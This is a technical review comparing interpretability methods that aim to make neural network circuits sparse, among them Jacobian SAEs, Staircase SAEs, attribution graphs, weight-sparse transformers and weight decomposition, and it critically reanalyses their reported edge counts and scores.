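The settings that produce the lowest scores, 81% below the ordinary SAEs' at layer 1 and 91% below at layer 2, also damage the model's predictions. At layer 2, the lowest score comes from the largest penalty, λ = 0.01. With that penalty, a few edges are enough to reproduce what the SAE pair does, but the pair imitates the MLP poorly. The average KL divergence along the curve is 0.04 from the pair's own output and 1.54 from the original model's.

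An output SAE that gave the same vector for every text would need no edges and would score zero on this version of the benchmark. A low score against the pair's own output is therefore a good result only if the output SAE also reconstructs its activations accurately.

With the smaller penalties chosen on the main score, JSAEs still do 48% better than ordinary SAEs at layer 1 and 31% better at layer 2. These pairs also score better against the original model, so the penalty does seem to make the graph sparser at the two middle layers. This gain is hard to see in the headline number, which averages it with losses elsewhere and with the effect of a less accurate copy.

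A poor copy can't be the main reason JSAEs do worse at layer 3, because they do worse there even against their own output, whatever the value of λ. Fillingham and colleagues suggest that they may not have tried the right λ, or that the first and last layers may be harder to make sparse. A λ below 0.001 might well help at layer 0, where the smallest penalty they tried already raised the score sevenfold, but changing λ between 0.001 and 0.0022 made little difference at layer 3. The layer 0 figures are also odd, because the ordinary SAEs score much worse against their own output than against the model's.

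### Why small derivatives may not mean fewer edges

The Jacobian penalty applies to each token separately, but SCALAR keeps or deletes an edge for the whole dataset, so its score also depends on how often tokens share edges. The TopK SAEs in the paper's comparison of designs use k = 10, so at most 100 of the 262,144 possible edges across an MLP can be active on one token. Too little sharing might explain the layer 3 result, though the paper doesn't report how often tokens share edges.

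A mismatch could also arise from swaps in which features make the output SAE's top k, since derivatives don't account for them. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how often such swaps occur in ordinary TopK SAEs at neighbouring layers of small Pythia models. Setting one active feature to zero changed which features the next SAE selected in 74–89% of cases. When it did, the features that entered or left accounted for 73–84% of the squared change in the next SAE's activations.

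On one pair of SAEs from Pythia-70M, predictions based on derivatives had a median error of 74% of the true change. Li reduced this to 12% by adding the predicted changes to every feature's score and then selecting the top k again. For a pair of ReLU SAEs, whose features don't compete for a place in the top k, the uncorrected error was 7.5%.

These results are compatible with the finding that derivatives predicted 97.7% of JSAE feature pairs well. Each input feature in those experiments had 32 active output features, so a failure rate of 2.3% per pair means about 0.7 failures each time one input changes. Li also studied attention and the MLP together, and counted features that became active as well as those that became inactive.

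It isn't clear how much we can learn about the language model from these swaps. In Li's experiments, the features that entered and left added up to a larger change than actually occurred in the model's activations, and a change in the SAE's reconstruction error cancelled the excess. On a subject-verb agreement task, the corrected feature predictions gave a worse estimate of the model's output than the uncorrected ones, with an average error of 0.285 compared with 0.146. SCALAR leaves out the reconstruction error, so this cancellation can't happen. Some of the damage from deleting an edge may therefore come from the SAE's cutoff rather than from the MLP. Li did not test JSAEs.

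*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) uses a penalty without derivatives to train crosscoders, which are dictionaries whose features can span several layers. For every MLP neuron and data point, it penalises all but the largest feature contribution to the neuron. If a single feature dominates a neuron's input, the neuron has little opportunity to combine features. Removal experiments confirmed that the penalty increased the dominant features' share of the computation.

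### Staircase SAEs

Fillingham and colleagues also tried to reduce interactions through the design of the SAE, without adding a penalty. They started from the fact that the residual stream carries much of its information unchanged from one layer to the next. Lerner, Balcells and colleagues found in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* that many features pass through from the previous layer. But two separately trained SAEs can describe the same information differently. If one has a single feature for French and the next has separate features for French questions and French statements, an analyst sees two edges even though the information hasn't changed.

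A Staircase SAE lets later layers reuse earlier features. The first SAE has 512 features, the second has the same 512 plus 512 new ones, and each later SAE adds another 512. The SAEs share the encoder and decoder weights of every feature they have in common. Each SAE has its own biases, which let it switch off features that are useless at its layer. The whole set has about as many trainable weights as separate SAEs with 512 features each, because each layer adds only 512 new features.

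The SAEs do use the shared features, and 55–75% of the active features at a given layer come from earlier layers. With the same number of weights, they raise the model's cross-entropy loss less than ordinary TopK SAEs do. When the researchers stopped later layers from adjusting the earlier features, the later SAEs mostly did not use those features and did worse than ordinary SAEs.

#### Absolute and relative scores

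More features also mean more possible edges. Across the second transformer block (layer 1), for example, a Staircase pair has 1,024 features on one side and 1,536 on the other, which allows six times as many edges as an ordinary pair. The paper therefore reports both the area itself (the absolute score) and the area divided by the number of possible edges (the relative score). It warns that inactive features can artificially improve the relative score, and that the absolute score can favour small dictionaries with dense connections.

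For whole transformer blocks, which include attention as well as the MLP, the abstract reports a relative improvement of 63%, but the absolute score is 29% worse. Both totals contain the same unit error as the JSAE total. With the units converted, the relative score is 72% better and the absolute score is 64% worse.

The relative score is misleading here because the researchers measured every curve only up to 262,144 edges. That is all the edges of an ordinary pair, but a sixth of a Staircase pair's at layer 1 and a twentieth at layer 3. The score then divides by all the possible edges, including the ones beyond the end of the curve. If a Staircase pair had exactly the same curve as an ordinary pair, it would still appear to be much better:

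| Layer | Absolute score | Possible edges compared with TopK | Relative gain if the curves were identical | Published relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% better | 2 times | 50% | 53% |
| 1 | 64.5% worse | 6 times | 83% | 72.6% |
| 2 | 107% worse | 12 times | 92% | 83% |
| 3 | 126% worse | 20 times | 95% | 89% |

At layer 1, the area rises from 262,000 to 431,000, which is a worse result, but dividing the second number by six makes it a 72.6% improvement. Layer 0 is the only layer where the Staircase pair does better than an identical curve would have.

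The absolute score is closer to what an analyst cares about because it compares the two designs at the same numbers of edges. By that measure, Staircase SAEs make whole transformer blocks harder to summarise at three of the four layers. Across the MLP with its residual connection, the published gains are 19% absolute and 60% relative, but converting the units reduces them to 3% and 52%. The absolute score there improves only at layer 0 and gets somewhat worse at the other three.

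The Staircase graph may be easier to read than its absolute score suggests. An edge from a reused feature to itself may need no explanation beyond the fact that the model kept the information. If many of the extra edges are of this kind, an analyst could skip them. The paper doesn't count them separately.

#### The check on GPT-2 small

Fillingham and colleagues repeated the Staircase comparison on three MLPs in GPT-2 small, again including the residual connection. The relative score improved by 39%, but the absolute score worsened by 23%. The unit error does not affect these totals. However, a Staircase pair has twice as many possible edges here, so the relative score would have improved by 50% even if the curves were identical. The relative gains at the three layers were 47%, 46% and 22%.

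The GPT-2 test was much smaller than the one on the toy model. It used three prompts and kept at most a million of the roughly 604 million possible edges between a pair of ordinary SAEs. If the area was measured only up to a million edges, as this description implies, the average KL divergence along the curve was between 6 and 8 for the ordinary SAEs and between 6 and 10 for the Staircase SAEs. Spreading the probability evenly over GPT-2's whole vocabulary would give a divergence of roughly 8. The test therefore mostly compared graphs that had lost nearly all of the model's ability to predict text, and it provides little evidence about which design needs fewer edges to preserve that ability. The researchers did not test JSAEs on GPT-2.

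In a blinded study, people compared 1,000 features from each design at layer 7 of GPT-2 small. They preferred the ordinary feature 348 times and the Staircase feature 342 times, and had no preference 310 times. The difference of 6 is smaller than the uncertainty of about 15 on each count, so there is no sign that sharing features made them harder to understand. The study didn't test whether people could understand the edges.

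### Why normalisation and attention are hard for JSAEs

The abstract of *SCALAR* says that JSAEs "cannot train effectively across transformer blocks" and attributes this to the size of the Jacobian. For a text of s tokens and a residual stream of d dimensions, the full table of derivatives can have s²d² entries. For GPT-2 small, with up to 1,024 tokens of 768 dimensions each, that is about 600 billion entries, or 2.25 terabytes of memory. The table has to cover pairs of positions because attention lets each position depend on all the earlier ones.

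LayerNorm, the normalisation step before each MLP and attention block, mixes the numbers within a position:

LN(x) = γ (x − mean) / standard deviation + β

Changing one entry of x changes the mean and standard deviation, and so changes every entry of the result. The normalisation's Jacobian therefore needs s × d² entries, about 600 million for GPT-2 small, or 2.4 gigabytes at four bytes each, though the paper gives 768 megabytes. Farnik and colleagues avoided the problem by placing their first SAE after the normalisation, but that isn't possible when the edges run between two points in the residual stream.

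Fillingham and colleagues replaced LayerNorm with a function called DynamicTanh and fine-tuned the model to work with it:

DyT(x) = γ tanh(αx) + β

Each output now depends on one input, so the derivatives form a short list that a program can multiply in cheaply. In the notation used earlier for JSAEs, with H for these derivatives, the Jacobian across the MLP and its residual connection is

J = E D + (E U) G (V H D)

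The first term comes from the residual connection. It gives every pair of active features an edge equal to the dot product of their encoder and decoder directions, even if the MLP does nothing. The researchers derive this formula and describe training JSAEs with it, but they report SCALAR scores for JSAEs only across the MLP alone.

LayerNorm is probably less of an obstacle than these memory figures suggest, because training never needs the whole table. It needs only the effect of moving along the decoder directions of the k active features. If x̂ is the normalised vector before the multiplication by γ, a small step along a direction v changes the result at the rate

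γ (v − mean(v) − x̂ · mean(x̂v)) / standard deviation

where x̂v is the product taken entry by entry. This takes a few sums per direction and no d × d table. Replacing LayerNorm also means studying a modified model.

Attention is harder even with this shortcut. With k = 10, a text of 1,024 tokens has about 52 million possible edges between active features at the same or earlier positions. These would fit in memory, but computing them means tracing the effects of 10,240 active features through the attention block at every training step. Li computed derivatives through whole transformer blocks one position at a time, holding the others fixed, which leaves out the edges between positions.

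End-to-end SAEs don't have this problem, because their training never computes a Jacobian. SCALAR could score them anywhere in the residual stream, but Fillingham and colleagues didn't include any. *proof of concept debugger for a small llm* describes end-to-end SAEs trained on a Shakespeare model with the same four layers and width of 64. These SAEs raised the cross-entropy loss by less than 0.05 with about 10 active features per token. Scoring SAEs like these alongside JSAEs and ordinary SAEs would take little compute and would show which kind of training leaves fewer edges.

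## Interaction counts in circuit tracing, 2025 to 2026

Researchers who trace computations through whole language models have mostly dealt with the number of edges in other ways. Anthropic researchers compute millions of edges for a prompt and then discard nearly all of them. OpenAI researchers trained models with so few non-zero weights that each part has few connections to begin with. Two of the researchers who developed the end-to-end SAE moved from studying features to studying the model's weights.

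### Attribution graphs for single prompts

*Circuit Tracing*, from March 2025, replaces a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. For each prompt, it freezes the attention patterns and normalisation at the original model's values and adds error nodes like those of Marks and colleagues. Each feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and errors. These contributions are the edges of an attribution graph.

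The size of the graph depends on L0, the average number of features active per token. Anthropic's largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. A prompt of 20 tokens therefore has about 4,700 active features. In roughly 5 million pairs of these features, one could affect the other because it is at an earlier layer and at the same or an earlier position.

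To shrink the graph, the researchers estimate how much each node influences the output along all paths. They keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of that influence, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500, but a pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

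The result depends heavily on the threshold. These are the figures for one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym. Completeness is the share of the important nodes' input that the remaining graph accounts for, and the third column is simply the number of pairs that so many nodes can form:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Most edges possible | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 27,730 | 0.87 |
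| 0.9 | 137 | 9,316 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 1,485 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 351 | 0.58 |

Analysts don't read all of these edges. They follow the strongest paths and manually group features with similar roles, such as three features that respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. The published diagrams show only a few such groups, and the researchers chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour those diagrams explain. Even with these shortcuts, Anthropic estimated that the work takes a few hours per circuit for prompts of only tens of words.

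The researchers also tested the edges on the original model. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn and compared the effect on later features with the influence the graph predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72. Part of this agreement is automatic, because with frozen attention a feature's direct effect on the next one almost has to match the graph. The more informative test is whether effects pass on correctly through further steps. One layer after a change, the replacement model and the original respond in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grow considerably over later layers.

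### Connections across all prompts

The fixed connections between transcoder features, which don't depend on the prompt, are harder to interpret. Ten million features have almost 50 trillion of them, and the strongest are often meaningless. In a sample of about 150 million tokens, many pairs of features were never active together, including a significant proportion of the pairs with extremely large positive weights. The connections between these pairs probably never affect what the model does.

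Weighting each connection by how often its two features are active together makes the strongest connections easier to interpret. However, it changes the ranking a great deal and works poorly for features that suppress each other. The researchers had more success with a narrow subject, two-digit addition. They needed only the features active on such problems, 2,931 of them in a smaller 18-layer model, and could interpret most of the connections. Those features still form up to 4.3 million pairs, though the features fall into a few regular types.

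Feature splitting makes it harder to apply what an analyst learns on one prompt to the next. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Features in larger transcoders were even less general. An analyst who has understood the edges into one "during" feature may therefore find a different one on the next prompt.

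### The missing objectives

Anthropic trained its transcoders on reconstruction error at every layer plus a penalty on feature activations. *Circuit Tracing* cites training for downstream activations and for sparse downstream interactions only as related work. According to the paper, Anthropic matched every layer rather than the output alone in the hope that the replacement model would stay closer to the original model's mechanisms. Braun and colleagues had added downstream reconstruction for the same reason.

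The reduction in edges here comes from the architecture. A feature that writes to many layers can replace a chain of similar features that pass on the same information. On one set of prompts, the average path from input to output has 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into features at layer 1. If the original model builds up the signal step by step, the shorter graph is easier to read but misrepresents how the model works.

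*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) gives some reason to take this risk seriously. It uses the Jacobian to check transcoders rather than train them, by computing the cosine similarity between a transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's. Nearly all of the agreement came from features that closely match single neurons. In two cross-layer transcoders, the more a feature wrote to other layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. The features that shorten the graph may therefore follow the MLP least closely, although this part of the study is preliminary.

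No published circuit-tracing method appears to train with the Jacobian penalty itself. KL training is more widely used, for example in Hu and colleagues' transcoder adapters and in work on sparse and decomposed weights.

### Making the model's weights sparse

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI took the most direct approach to reducing the number of edges. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is non-zero. An edge is a single non-zero weight between two nodes, such as a neuron and one coordinate of the residual stream, and is the same for every text.

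They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that still performs it when every other node is fixed at its average value. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model with the same loss on its training text. Deleting only the circuit's nodes severely harmed performance, so the model relies on them.

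Because the edges don't change with the text, one can count both the edges a task uses and all the edges of the components involved. The circuit for closing strings uses 9 edges, while its four main components have 41 in total. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could understand these components without knowing the task in advance. They are less hopeful about a circuit that decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and parts the researchers left out of their explanation have another 1,217.

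Their account of the bracket circuit correctly predicted an error. The model measures nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this error, as did dense models of similar ability. A researcher needed about a day to explain each of three circuits by hand, including checks by intervention. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in such models make sense individually, far more than in dense models.

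A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an equally capable dense model. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they don't expect the method to produce a frontier model.

One method explains an existing dense model by training a weight-sparse model beside it and connecting the two with "bridges" before every attention block and MLP. Each bridge encodes the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and decodes them back, so it is in effect an SAE whose features are the sparse model's activations. Part of the loss is the KL divergence between the dense model's output and the output of a run that switches between the two models partway through. Training is therefore meant to preserve the dense model's output, as in end-to-end SAEs, while keeping the connections between features sparse,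 as in Jacobian SAEs.

The evidence so far is limited. In one experiment, changing the sparse model's signal for quotation mark type and carrying the change across a bridge sharply raised the dense model's probability of closing a double-quoted string with a single quote. A second experiment, on code that should end in a colon or a new line, had a weaker effect. Both experiments changed one node at a time. They suggest that the two models represent some of the same information, but they do not show that the sparse model's edges match how the dense model computes it.

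### From features to pieces of the weights

Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey, who had worked on the end-to-end SAE, turned to decomposing weights in January 2025. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) split a network's weights into simple components that add up to the original weights, with only a few needed for any one input. They argued that SAEs don't seem to find a single correct set of units, leave significant reconstruction errors, fail to explain the geometry of features, and optimise for sparsity, which may be a poor proxy for interpretability. They also found it unclear how to get from a list of active directions to the mechanisms that connect them. Their method kept an end-to-end objective, since the selected components had to reproduce the network's output. In some cases the components also had to reproduce hidden activations, so that they didn't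 reach the same output by a different computation. The experiments covered only toy models, and in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) called the method impractical because it needed too much computation and was too sensitive to training settings.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, extended the approach to a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as a sum of pieces, each of which reads from one direction and writes to another. Training identifies the pieces that matter for each token and requires the output to stay close to the original, measured by KL divergence, when any combination of the other pieces is partly or wholly switched off. There are too many combinations to test, so training includes an adversarial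 optimiser that searches for the most damaging ones. The decomposed model uses about 10,000 pieces overall and an average of 205 per token.

For single predictions, they prune further. After "The princess lost", the original model gives *her* a probability of 0.586. They looked for the pieces behind this prediction twice, once with the adversary and once by simply deleting everything else:

| How they pruned | Pieces left | Probability of *her* with the rest deleted | Probability when the adversary sets the rest |
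|---|---|---|---|
| With the adversary | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |
| By deletion only | 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |

The six pieces are an incomplete explanation because they leave out whatever suppresses competing predictions. Testing by deletion alone doesn't reveal this, because the six pieces do better than the full model when the others are deleted. But the result collapses when the adversary restores some of the deleted pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the same problem affects much of the research on circuits, which usually tests them only by deletion.

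I wouldn't treat 150 as the true number either. It depends on how strong the adversary is, and a strong enough one breaks the whole decomposition. The KL divergence from the original model rises from 0.83 after 20 steps of the adversary's search to 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness would be desirable anyway.

The same analysis of "The prince lost" produced 160 pieces, 95 of which also appear at the same position in the princess graph, leaving 65 new pieces to learn for someone who already understood that graph. Because the two prompts are nearly identical, this overlap is weak evidence of how fast the total would grow over ordinary text.

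Bushnaq and colleagues compared weight pieces with transcoders. When each method used its usual loss, the weight pieces preserved the model's predictions better at the same number of active parts. That advantage disappeared when they trained both methods on matching objectives, but the transcoders overfitted to their training objective and did worse when the test differed from the training. This fits the Goodhart objection to end-to-end SAEs.

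In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey say that decomposing large models also takes vast computing power. They propose finding only the components that process a chosen set of inputs.

### Why nobody can rank the methods by these numbers

| Method | What training makes sparse | Edges | Counted over | What the edges describe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
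| Jacobian SAEs | Features and derivatives | At most 1,024 (k = 32) | One token | One original MLP |
| Attribution graphs | Features | Often tens of thousands after pruning | One prompt | A replacement model |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Weights, and activations mildly | 9 used, 41 in total | One task; all data | A new model |
| Weight decomposition | Pieces of the weights used on each token | At most about 11,000 among 150 pieces | One prediction | The original model's weights |

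An edge is defined differently in each row. In a weight-sparse transformer, it is one multiplication. In an attribution graph, it adds up every route from one feature to another through attention heads and residual connections, so it can represent many weights.

The counts also depend on how much of the behaviour a circuit has to explain. Gao and colleagues write that the SAE circuits of Marks and colleagues need thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges to explain a model's behaviour. The circuit Marks and colleagues annotated by hand was far smaller but captured much less of the behaviour. Similarly, the choice between deletion and an adversary changed the size of the princess graph 25-fold, more than the 16-fold advantage of weight-sparse models over dense ones.

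Where researchers delete an edge also matters. *SCALAR* tested its deletions in the real MLP. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) uses sparse regression to predict SAE features from earlier ones and reports that a small subset of edges governs the prediction. It removes individual features from the language model but removes edges only from the fitted regression, so the edge result may not hold in the model.

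Some attribution graphs are small partly because they omit the interactions that determine attention patterns. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off at "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, but none that explain why the model attended to that word, because the method takes the attention pattern as given. By contrast, the nine edges of the string-closing circuit include the ones that direct attention to the opening quotation mark.
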